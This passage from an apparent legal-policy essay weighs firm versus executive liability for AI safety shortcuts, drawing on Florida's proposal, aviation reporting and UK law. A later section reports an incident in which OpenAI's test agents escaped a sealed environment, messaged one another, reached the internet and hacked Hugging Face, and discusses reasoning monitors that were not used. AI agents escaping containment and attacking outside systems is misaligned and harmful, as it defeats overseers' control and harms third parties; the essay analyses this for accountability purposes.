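The definition of the offence matters even more. A chief executive can always prevent a model from causing harm by not releasing it. If the offence were that a model had helped someone commit a crime, he could almost never claim he was powerless to prevent it, however thoroughly the lab had tested the model.

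### Florida's "practical control" proposal

On 8 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed an offence of roughly that kind for companies. A business that owns, controls or distributes an AI system could face criminal penalties if the system took part in a crime. The proposal would also cover companies with "practical control" over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Penalties could include fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and suspension of business in the state.

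As announced, Florida's proposed legislation would apply only to companies. According to the official statement quoted by MLex in *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026), the corporation behind a chatbot can face charges, though the chatbot itself cannot. All the penalties listed in State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable* are for a convicted "business".

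It is unknown whether the offence would require fault. Uthmeier's office released no full bill text and did not specify what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove, as The Capitolist noted in *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). Legislators will not consider the proposal before March 2027 unless Florida calls a special session.

In *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, Perry (2026) reports that Uthmeier acknowledged the state can't imprison a company and said his office was examining how involved executives had been and how much they had known. Those questions fit a standard that bases liability on knowledge. In April his office had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. The man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University had consulted the company's chatbot. *Attorney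 General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, shows that the office sought charts of OpenAI's executives and senior managers on three dates, including the day of the shooting. Such charts help to establish who held which post, but not what anyone knew. Florida has also brought a civil suit that names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

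If legislators extended "practical control" to individuals, they would have to word the law carefully, because the person with the most practical control over a safety setting may be the engineer who changes it on a manager's orders. *Operational Agency* (2026) warns that liability for failures of complex AI systems may fall on the nearest human, whatever that person controlled. *Park* avoids some of this danger by requiring authority as well as responsibility.

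### Punishment without fault

Many lawyers think it unjust to punish people severely when they have done nothing wrong. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, notes that the Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to public-welfare and regulatory offences with modest penalties. He would give companies a defence of reasonable precautions, because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation that a conviction carries. The point is stronger for individuals, because they can go to prison.

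Defenders of the doctrine can reply that courts have sometimes imposed light penalties, though the law allows heavier ones. Park paid $250 in all, while Dotterweich paid $1,500 and served 60 days' probation. But the statute in Park's case allowed a year in prison for a first offence and three for a second, and the DeCosters did go to prison. A $250 fine is also too small to worry the head of a supermarket chain. The disgrace of a conviction might worry him, but that disgrace is a large part of what makes it unfair to convict a blameless person.

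A civil penalty based on pay would be a better compromise. At 15 per cent, the British regulator's starting rate in Carlos Abarca's case, an executive earning $2 million would owe $300,000 and have no criminal record. Legislators would need to cap the amount. Bloomberg Law's *The War on Buckyballs* criticises an attempt to use the doctrine to make a former officer pay for a very expensive product recall, although nobody had alleged wrongdoing.

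The powerlessness defence is a weaker reply because it protects people who lacked authority, but not a chief executive who had authority and used it carefully. Courts could stretch "powerless" to cover anyone who took every reasonable precaution, but they would then be applying a negligence rule.

Frankfurter relied on "the good sense of prosecutors" to spare the blameless. That trust was reasonable in Park's case because a specialist agency had written to him twice. Prosecutors' good sense is a less reassuring safeguard when an elected attorney general can win votes by charging a famous AI executive.

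Strict liability is easiest to defend when the duty is simple to check. Slabe accepts it for regulatory failures such as releasing a model without a required audit. A similar rule would impose a civil fine on the chief executive if the lab released a model before finishing its promised tests. The executive could avoid the fine by refusing to approve a release until they had seen the completed results. But a prosecutor seeking a prison sentence should have to prove at least negligence, beyond reasonable doubt.

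## The case for holding the firm liable and not individuals

Some reformers would hold only the lab liable and stop trying to prove an executive's negligence. They argue that the fault often lies in how a lab works and not in any one person, that a court can be sure the lab failed without knowing which employee was at fault, and that people who fear punishment hide their mistakes.

### Fault in the organisation itself

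Philip Pettit made the moral case for holding firms responsible in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007). He holds that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can judge which is which, and has enough control to act on its judgment. A lab deciding whether to release a model seems to qualify, because it has evaluators who gather evidence, a committee that judges it, and the power to delay the release.

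Control is the disputed part, because a lab acts only through its staff. Pettit replies with the example of water boiling in a closed flask. When the flask cracks, a particular molecule has struck the glass, but the boiling made it almost certain that one would. Similarly, a lab that rewards people for meeting launch dates and gives its evaluators no veto makes it very likely that somebody will cut a test. If the head of product had resigned in April, his successor might well have cut the test too.

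Pettit also worries that if the law could punish only individuals, people would have an incentive to organise a company so that each of them had an excuse, such as ignorance or pressure from above, and nobody was held responsible for what they did together.

But Pettit thinks people who carry out a group's decision are still responsible for their own part, and the group is responsible for whatever is left over. His argument supports punishing the firm alone only when everyone in it has a valid excuse. The head of product had a written warning, and so probably doesn't have one.

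### Proof against the firm

The stronger argument is that individual guilt is hard to prove, and English law supplies some evidence for it. Until 2008 a court could convict a company of manslaughter only if a "directing mind", meaning someone at the very top, was personally guilty of it. The Home Office's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2005) counted 34 prosecutions for work-related manslaughter since 1992, in which only six organisations had been convicted, all of them small. The owner of a small firm may give a dangerous order in person, but in a large firm the order passes through several managers. Prosecutors failed to convict the operators of manslaughter after both the Channel ferry disaster of 1987 and the Southall rail crash of 1997.

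Holding only the firm liable avoids the need to prove which individual was to blame. A court could not tell which of the three engineers who shared an account had deleted the long exercises, but it could be certain that somebody at the lab had, so a claim against the lab could succeed without identifying the engineer.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

One proposal for AI also makes the lab's own fault irrelevant. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published a model law for American states called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It classifies frontier development as an abnormally dangerous activity, a legal category that already covers storing explosives, and makes developers liable for catastrophic harm however careful they were. The harm must involve at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or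 illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues for letting victims sue and letting a state's attorney general seek up to $5 million per violation, with no cap in infrastructure cases. If one developer trained a model and another fine-tuned it, a victim could recover the whole sum from either. The paper supports this partly because proof is difficult when victims cannot see the design and safety choices that labs make.

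In the hospital case, four deaths fall short of 100, so the families would have to argue that shutting down a hospital group disrupted critical infrastructure. If they succeeded, they would not have to show that anyone cut the tests, let alone who did it or what he knew. An ordinary claim needed three findings about causation, with a combined probability of about 44 per cent. Under the bill, the families would not have to prove that full tests would have exposed the ability or that the committee would have acted on the results. They would still have to show that the gang would have failed without this lab's model, and they would win if a court put the probability of that at 70 per cent.

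The law professor Gabriel Weil favours strict liability because it gives an AI lab a reason to consider whether it should build a model at all, an argument that has little to do with proof. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) points out that when an SUV kills a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask AI labs only whether they followed established safety practices. Under strict liability, a lab would have to pay for the harm even if it had followed them.

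The bill may cover individuals as well as firms, although its sponsors' summary describes developers as companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Its definition of a developer includes any person who controls one through "day-to-day managerial authority" over training, evaluation or release. A court might read that as meaning parent companies, but the bill expressly exempts individual board members who lack such authority, which implies that individuals who have it are covered. A chief executive who closely manages a lab could then owe billions of dollars without being at fault, a far harsher result than John Park's $250 fine. A legislature that wanted to hold only firms liable should say so in the definition.

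### A failure-to-prevent offence

Slabe proposes a criminal offence for companies instead. The prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold, and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include use inside the lab. The company would then be guilty unless it proved, on the balance of probabilities, that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

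He borrows this structure from the British offence of failure to prevent fraud, created in 2023. The company bears the burden of proof because it has the evidence. Lord Sharkey made the same argument about bankers, but the burden is easier to accept here because a company can't be sent to prison.

Slabe wants a criminal offence partly because civil liability depends on victims being willing to sue. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face did not sue, and partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage. A criminal court could also order a convicted lab to withdraw a model or rebuild its safety programme under supervision.

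Slabe keeps a defence partly to preserve the meaning of a conviction, and partly because AI has a much wider range of good uses than an activity like transporting nuclear waste. A rule that convicted careful and careless labs alike would deter a lot of valuable work. The defence also gives the court a reason to examine a lab's precautions, and Slabe wants "a trial of the safeguards, with evidence, in public".

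| Question | Model bill | Slabe's offence |
|---|---|---|
| Who cut the tests? | Irrelevant | Irrelevant to the charge, but the lab may raise it |
| What did that person know? | Irrelevant | Irrelevant to the charge, but the lab may raise it |
| Did the AI system cause the harm? | Victim must prove it | Prosecutor must prove it |
| Were the lab's precautions reasonable? | Irrelevant | Lab must prove it |

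A due diligence defence can let a firm escape liability by blaming an individual. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer full price. Tesco escaped conviction by showing that it had a proper system of supervision and that the store manager had not followed it. The House of Lords held that the manager was too junior for his failure to count as the company's. A lab could present an excellent testing policy and blame the head of product for ignoring it. To prevent this, a legislature could make the lab prove that its procedures worked in practice and that someone checked on the people running them.

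### Whether blame silences people

Most of the evidence that people report more when they have less to fear comes from aviation. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Police and prosecutors can still investigate separately.

After an airliner crashed in Virginia in December 1974, killing 92 people, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots and others to report safety problems. It received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an American pilots' association. The pilots' union objected to the reports going to the FAA, which could punish the union's members. In 1976 the space agency NASA took over the reports. Its analysts removed the names, and the FAA agreed not to discipline anyone involved in an incident that somebody had reported in time. *The Aviation Safety Reporting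 System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) quotes an evaluation which found that the new scheme had increased the flow of information.

From the start, the protection excluded crimes and accidents, and the FAA could still punish recklessness, gross negligence and wilful misconduct if it found the evidence elsewhere. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish what he called "blanket immunity", but settled for a compromise after pilots' groups protested. Dyer's *Aviation Safety and Reporting System ASRS in Jeopardy* explains that the conditions are now tighter. The person must report within ten days, the act must have been inadvertent and not criminal, and nobody can use the waiver more than once in five years.

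Safety specialists call this approach "just culture". European aviation law defines it similarly, as protecting staff whose decisions fit their training and experience, but not those guilty of gross negligence or wilful violations.

Denmark comes closest to measuring what happens to safety reporting when the law changes. In 1997 its freedom of information law forced the aviation regulator to disclose the contents of safety reports. According to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors, the number of reports had fallen by 1998 to half the 1996 level. In August 2001 a new law made reporting compulsory, kept the reports confidential and barred prosecutions based on them. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) puts the rise in pilots' reports at more than 75 per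 cent.

Some of the 75 per cent rise may be recovery from the earlier fall. If it was measured from the low level of 1998, it would have brought reports back to only about 88 per cent of the 1996 level. Denmark also introduced compulsory reporting, confidentiality and immunity on the same day, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The earlier fall is more informative, because disclosure changed while the penalties apparently did not. It suggests that publicity alone can deter people from reporting, although disclosure may also have made prosecution seem more likely.

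More reports do not necessarily mean that people are more honest or that flying is safer. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, 2007) notes large increases wherever reporting systems became confidential, and treats them as a sign that people were more willing to report. But counts also depend on who does the counting. After the American air traffic controllers' strike of 1981, the FAA cited a falling number of near-collisions as evidence of safety. A consumer group then obtained the raw reports and found that many had never reached the database. The FAA raised its figures from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984 (Moore, *Aviation Safety*, 1987). In 1985 pilots and crews reported 758 near-collisions, yet there were only 24 mid-air collisions, the second-lowest total in 20 years.

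Some evidence from Denmark suggests that reports helped. Reports there revealed that private aircraft were straying onto runways, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout, and the regulator ran a safety campaign in late 2002. Christensen counts 52 such incidents in 2003 and 9 in 2006. Pilots had not stopped reporting in general, since the regulator still received about 3,700 reports of all kinds a year. But these figures aren't enough to establish that the campaign caused the fall, let alone that immunity did.

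These findings carry over to AI labs for some kinds of error. An engineer who forgets to switch a misuse filter back on is much like a pilot who drifts from the assigned altitude. She may be the only person who knows about the mistake, and the lab needs her to report it quickly. But a safety shortcut is usually deliberate, so the person who orders it seldom needs an incentive to discover it. The American waiver would not protect the head of product, because he meant to cut the tests, and it would be odd to give lab executives more protection than pilots get.

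The aviation figures don't measure what managers write down, which matters more for proving a shortcut. If individuals were liable, a head of evaluations who knew that her email could help send a colleague to prison might phone him instead. But a lab facing a ruinous fine would have much the same reason to discourage written warnings. Holding only the firm liable therefore doesn't remove the incentive to keep quiet, though it may weaken it for junior staff.

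### Why Britain's corporate manslaughter law leaves individuals out

Since 2008, Britain has had an offence that applies only to organisations. The *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* removed the need to prove a guilty directing mind. According to the Act's *Explanatory Notes* (2007), an organisation's guilt depends on gross negligence in how it runs its activities. Section 18 of the Act adds that no individual can be guilty of helping or encouraging the offence.

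The British government considered punishing individual officers before deciding against it. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had argued in 1996 that an offence stressing the organisation's own liability should not punish individuals. In 2000 ministers worried that this would deter too little, and asked whether officers who contributed to a fatal management failure should face disqualification or prison. Responses were evenly split. By 2005 the Home Office had decided that the law's real defect was its failure to convict organisations, and it dropped the idea. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, was disappointed that directors would not face jail.

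Personnel Today reported that Parliament's Home Affairs Committee wanted an offence of "secondary liability" for individuals who contributed to a firm's offence. The committee also feared that a law based on failures by senior management would give bosses a "perverse incentive" to hand safety decisions to junior staff. The government replied in 2006 that a person normally counts as an accessory only if they knew of the main offence or intended it. Anyone who saw the whole pattern of gross failure and supported it could probably already be charged with manslaughter.

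That reply makes sense for someone who saw everything, but it doesn't help with a manager who made one careless decision and never saw the pattern. The Act excludes individuals from only one offence, though, so he may still face other charges. Prosecutors can charge an individual with gross negligence manslaughter, or use health and safety law against a director whose consent, connivance or neglect led to the company's offence. Courts can also disqualify directors in some circumstances.

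In the hospital case, a manslaughter charge against the head of product would be difficult because the prosecutor would have to prove that he owed the patients a duty of care and ignored a serious and obvious risk of death. The lab might escape the corporate offence too. Its lawyers would argue that it owed nothing to patients who were never its customers, and that the gang's deliberate crime broke the causal chain. But the Home Office thought in 2005 that only an extraordinary intervening act would break the chain, and it is hard to call an attack extraordinary when the lab had planned three weeks of tests for the ability to carry one out.

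More recently, Britain has moved the other way. *Corporate Criminal Liability under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025* examines a clause that attributes to the company any crime a senior manager commits while acting within the scope of their authority. This makes it easier to convict a large firm, but the prosecutor must first prove that a senior manager is guilty.

### Fines, bonuses and the people who decide

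If fines are too small to deter labs, that is a reason for bigger fines or more inspections, but it doesn't by itself justify punishing individuals. Critics of firm-only liability say that companies treat fines as a cost of doing business, and the former head of a Massey Energy subsidiary testified that his company had done so. A fine deters a lab only if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the gain from the shortcut. If launching two weeks early earns a lab $50 million and regulators catch one shortcut in ten, the fine would have to be more than $500 million. California's maximum is far below that, and even the European Commission's would probably be too small for a lab with a turnover of €10 billion.

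The complaint that decision-makers keep their gains is harder to answer. The head of product might collect a bonus for the June launch and leave before the lab pays a fine three years later. Shareholders would bear the cost, and so might employees who had opposed the shortcut. Slabe replies that a corporate conviction also threatens the careers and reputations of the company's officers. A founder who owns a fifth of the lab would also lose about $100 million if the lab paid a $500 million fine. Neither point applies well to a salaried manager who has already moved to a rival.

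Critics also object that firms act only through people, so a fine achieves nothing until somebody in the firm behaves differently. Defenders agree, and expect the board to bring about that change. A board that fears a large fine can stop paying bonuses for meeting launch dates and let evaluators veto a launch. It also knows far more than a court about which managers are careless, and can act against them without proof beyond reasonable doubt. But it may punish whoever is easiest to blame, particularly where prosecutors offer leniency to firms that turn in employees.

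### When penalties on individuals add something

The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell asked in 1993 whether the state should punish employees at all if it already makes their firm pay for the harm. Their answer depends on how severely the firm can discipline its staff. A firm that must pay will try to make its employees careful, but the worst it can usually do is dismiss them. Public penalties add little if the threat of dismissal is enough, but a fine or prison can add a good deal when an employee could do so much harm that losing a job is too weak a deterrent. A head of product who could find an equally good job within a month, for example, would lose very little by being dismissed.

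The firm's own incentives can also be too weak. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a company cannot pay more than it has, so damages do too little to prevent the largest disasters. Suppose a lab worth $20 billion could spend $50 million on tests that would cut the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe by one in a thousand. The tests would save the public $200 million on average, but they would save the lab only $20 million, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. A lab that cared only about money would skip them, even under strict liability.

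Making executives pay for the catastrophe would hardly help, since they have even less money than the lab. A penalty for skipping the tests would work better, because it only has to outweigh the gain from the shortcut. If regulators caught one shortcut in five, a lab that stood to gain $50 million would be deterred by a fine of more than $250 million, which it could afford to pay. An executive who stood to gain a $500,000 bonus would need to face a penalty of more than $2.5 million, or an equally costly ban from the industry. The lab would have to be barred from reimbursing the executive, or the penalty would become another fine on the firm.

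Firm and individual liability therefore serve different purposes, and a legislature can use both. Only the firm is likely to have enough money to compensate the hospital's patients, and only the firm can change how it approves releases. Penalties on individuals matter most where the firm cannot or will not discipline the person who made the decision. The board could dismiss the head of product and withhold his bonus, but nobody inside the lab can do the same to the chief executive if he controls the board.

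## Whether a lab's records can show who decided

A board or court has to find out who took a safety shortcut before it can penalise them. This looks easy in the invented hospital case, because the head of evaluations put her warning in writing and copied in the chief executive. Real labs publish far less about how they make decisions. One of the fullest accounts is OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident in which its models hacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. The report times many of the models' actions to the minute, but it names no staff and refers to them only as teams, responders and leaders.

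### The warning signs from late May

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. The models were supposed to work separately in a sealed environment, but many of them found ways to contact one another and reach the internet, then attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI describes five points at which staff noticed something or made a decision about the tests.

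| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did | Missing from the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An "internal team" saw an agent exchanging messages and getting forbidden internet access | No response described | Which team it was, and whether it told anyone |
| 27 June | Responders to a security alert traced similar activity to a test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test | Who received this advice, and who made the decision |
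| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | They took it offline, closed the gaps they knew of and rebuilt it | Whether anyone mentioned the earlier sightings |
| 7 July | Nothing further | OpenAI resumed the tests | Who approved this |
| 19–20 July | An alert led responders to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face | Who gave the order |

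The models got into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, more than six weeks after the first sighting and two weeks after the on-call staff gave their advice.

OpenAI says that in early July the agents' message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Perhaps nobody had told them, or somebody had told them in terms they did not understand, or the information was in a ticket they had not read. If the staff did not tell them, the fault might lie with the staff or with whoever had failed to tell the staff what to report. If the leaders had an unread ticket, they would have more to explain. A handful of messages from those six weeks would probably show which of these happened, but the report quotes none.

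OpenAI explains the slow response by saying that this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. It has promised rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, and says it will "clarify decision rights" for pausing tests, isolating systems and approving restarts. So perhaps nobody was sure in June who could stop a test. If so, even a complete set of messages might show only that several people assumed the decision was somebody else's.

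The technical report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account that OpenAI published on the same day, says "should have". A lawyer would notice the difference, because "could have" means only that an earlier response was possible, while "should have" comes close to admitting that somebody fell short. In both places, though, OpenAI adds that it is speaking with hindsight.

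### Tests without the usual safeguards

OpenAI deliberately ran these tests without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products. It had a good reason, since a filter that stops a model from attempting an attack also hides whether the model could have carried it out. Turning the filters off was therefore not a safety shortcut, unless OpenAI had promised, planned or been advised to keep them on.

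The lack of monitoring is harder to defend. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But it improved its monitoring of this sort of behaviour while investigating the incident, so the monitors available to staff in early July might have been worse.

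It is also unclear whether anybody decided to leave the tests unmonitored. If an engineer proposed monitoring them in June and a manager refused, there may be an email. If nobody raised the idea, there is no decision to find, and an investigator would have to ask whose job it was to think of it. The main model involved was a research prototype, and OpenAI says only a small number of its staff used it, so the list of people to ask should be short. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report also omits the exact instructions its researchers gave the models. Those instructions would help show how much thought somebody had given to keeping the models within bounds.

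### What could be proved under each rule

Nobody has shown that any individual at OpenAI broke the law. Doing so would require additions to the public record, and these would differ greatly across the four positions on who should be held responsible.

Whether someone meets a knowledge standard depends on which fact they had to know. The team in May knew that an agent had got onto the internet, and the on-call staff in June knew that agents were using an internal service to communicate. But OpenAI has published nothing to suggest that any employee knew before 20 July that its models had attacked another company. That matters for hacking charges in particular because, as the security researcher Marcus Hutchins points out in a quote in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, breaking into a website is a crime only if someone does it knowingly.

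A rule that required knowledge only of the unsafe test would be easier to satisfy, but it would first catch the people who had noticed the problem. OpenAI's own statement would support the leaders, though so far nobody has tested it under oath. Combining what the different teams knew would show the firm's collective knowledge, and no published evidence points to wilful blindness by anyone.

Under a reasonable-steps standard, a regulator would start from the leaders' ignorance and ask what they had done to make sure that a sighting like the one in May reached them. It would also ask what they tried to find out on 5 July, when they learned that agents had taken over an internal service, and why the tests were running again two days later. They may have good answers, since responders had closed the routes they knew about and the agents then used flaws that nobody had known of. But to judge those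 answers, the regulator would need to know who was in charge of each area and what information they had. The British regulator could fine Carlos Abarca of TSB because it had his statement of responsibilities, his supplier's letter and the paragraph he sent to the board. No comparable records are public for anyone at OpenAI.

Liability by position could work with far fewer records, because an organisation chart may be enough to show who had power over the tests. It would still require OpenAI to have broken a law, which nobody has established. The vaguer the lab's rules about who could stop a test, the more senior the people held liable would be. The on-call staff only "advised", which suggests that they did not have the final say, and a middle manager with no clear right to stop a test could plausibly claim to have been powerless. A chief executive could not make that claim, because a chief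 executive can stop any test. OpenAI describes two senior bodies, a Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations to the leadership and a board committee that oversees safety. It says that both have reviewed its response to the incident, but not whether either considered these tests beforehand.

The case against the firm is the closest to complete. OpenAI accepts that its models carried out the attack, that its staff had seen earlier signs, and that the incident "should never have occurred". A claimant would still have to show which duty OpenAI had breached and what loss followed, but would not have to identify any employee.

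American rules of evidence add to the difficulty of proving that individuals, and not only their firm, are to blame. Courts generally admit a company's published statements as evidence against the company. Those statements are usually hearsay when used against an executive who neither wrote nor adopted them, so a prosecutor would need the original messages or a witness. Courts also generally refuse to treat improvements made after an accident, such as OpenAI's new rules on escalation, as proof that someone was negligent before it.

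### What the outside investigators could ask

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study the incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, received about 1,300 transcripts of the models' work and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

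This access was generous by outside standards, but it was limited to the models. METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why. They agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period.

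The sighting in late May fell outside those dates. The on-call advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July fell inside them, but none of the seven questions was about decisions by OpenAI's staff. A longer period would not have helped much without another question about those decisions.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Investigators who depend on invitations also have a reason to be lenient. While drafting the report, METR worried that a harsh one might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. It admits that this affected some of its judgement calls, but it stands by its findings.

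METR had asked for more on 28 July, the day before it settled terms with OpenAI, when it published a description of what a proper investigation would involve. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the list included interviewing staff, running the models involved and searching their training data. But METR wanted the interviews to find out why models misbehave, so an investigator could have everything on that list and never ask who approved a restart.

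Members of Congress have asked questions closer to that one, so far without much force behind them:

- Representative Greg Casar requested the logs and asked about "any potential negligence on the part of OpenAI", in a letter published by Representative Casar's office. OpenAI replied on 31 August, pointing mostly to material that was already public. Casar called the reply insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs, according to a second letter from Representative Casar's office.
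- Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote on 9 September that OpenAI had "dictated the terms" of the outside review and allowed data from only a single week. The letter, from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), cites *The New York Times*. METR's own account is close to this, except that the agreed period was longer than the week that supplied most of the data.
- Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation through the subcommittee he chairs, which oversees disaster management, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. He sent the company 16 questions, with replies due by 1 October, and asked for documents on its policies and on how it had dealt with rogue agents, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

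Hawley also accused OpenAI of redacting "many important details" and of being reckless in continuing to test, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. If he meant recklessness in the legal sense, he would have to show that a particular person was aware of the danger. The on-call advice and the restart are the obvious places to look for that evidence, but the public record doesn't show who was involved in either or what they saw.

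A company that answers a senator's letter badly risks little more than embarrassment, because the letter is not a subpoena. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate what OpenAI did. As far as they know, everyone who has examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in specialists such as METR.

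There might have been no inquiry if the models had attacked only OpenAI. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the breach to its own tests. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary on the affair, calls it fortunate that the agents chose an outside target, because otherwise the public would not know about OpenAI's internal failures. Its author still doubts that we will ever learn what happened inside the company. Most safety shortcuts have no outside victim to report them, so investigators will often start with less information than they had here.

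### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed approval

An earlier dispute at OpenAI was about what one named person had told another. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to review models before release. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recounts that Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the company's legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the safety board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who told her he had not said that.

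The story reached OpenAI's directors in the autumn of 2023 in a document from Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, shortly before they dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Testifying under oath in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo criticising Altman and said that most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. This is good evidence of what Sutskever told the directors, but much weaker evidence of what Altman told Murati, because Sutskever was passing on somebody else's account.

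The only finding that bears on the episode is general. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal, and the firm examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had concluded that the directors had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, and that his conduct had not required his removal. The published summary does not mention GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenAI did not release a full report.

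So there is an allegation in a book and testimony about how it reached the board, but no finding on whether it is true. Altman might have misled Murati, but he might equally have misremembered a conversation, or the lawyer might have said something ambiguous and then forgotten it. Even if Hagey's account is entirely right, OpenAI took a shortcut only if the board's rules covered GPT-4 Turbo and the company skipped the review. A one-line exemption signed by the lawyer would have settled the matter.

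However, a signature doesn't always prove what a person knew. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Altman wrote that he had not known about this and should have. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers to take equity back. The signature shows that he approved the documents, but not that he had read the relevant clause, since executives sign many long documents. Under a knowledge standard, the two sides could dispute whether he had read it. His remark that he should have known would matter more under a reasonable-steps standard.

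### Suits against Sam Altman and unnamed employees

People who sue a lab can obtain its internal messages, which is one reason to name individuals before knowing exactly what they did. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in a California court. They allege that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o up to May 2024 to get ahead of a Google event, that this compressed months of planned safety testing into a week, and that he overruled staff who wanted more time.

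Besides Altman, the complaint names ten "John Doe" employees who it says took part in, directed or authorised decisions to bypass the company's safety testing. California lets claimants use placeholder names for defendants they can't yet identify, and put in the real names later. This is a sensible way to deal with the problem of many hands, because the family can sue first and find out afterwards who sent which message. But an engineer who ran the shortened tests as instructed could read the complaint and not know whether they were one of the ten.

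OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. In its November 2025 response, it argued that Raine had misused the product and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That argument is mainly about causation and doesn't address who set the launch date.

Some independent evidence about the tests comes from *The Washington Post*, which reported in July 2024, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to finish testing GPT-4o within a week. A spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The report supports the claim that staff were short of time, but it does not establish that Altman personally overruled anyone. The family needs to prove that he did to hold him liable as well as the company. An officer is generally liable for a wrong that they took part in or directed, and running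 the company is not enough.

The claim that Altman was personally involved also matters for gathering evidence, because American courts often protect the head of a large company from being questioned under oath unless that person has personal knowledge of the facts. Plaintiffs who allege that he moved a date and overruled specific objections will probably be allowed to question him, but alleging only that he was in charge as chief executive may not be enough.

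Florida's civil suit of June 2026 also names Altman. The state may have an advantage over the Raines, because the management charts it demanded in its criminal investigation would show whom to question. Like the Raines' complaint, though, Florida's lists only what the state hopes to prove.

### Logs, deleted messages and lawyers

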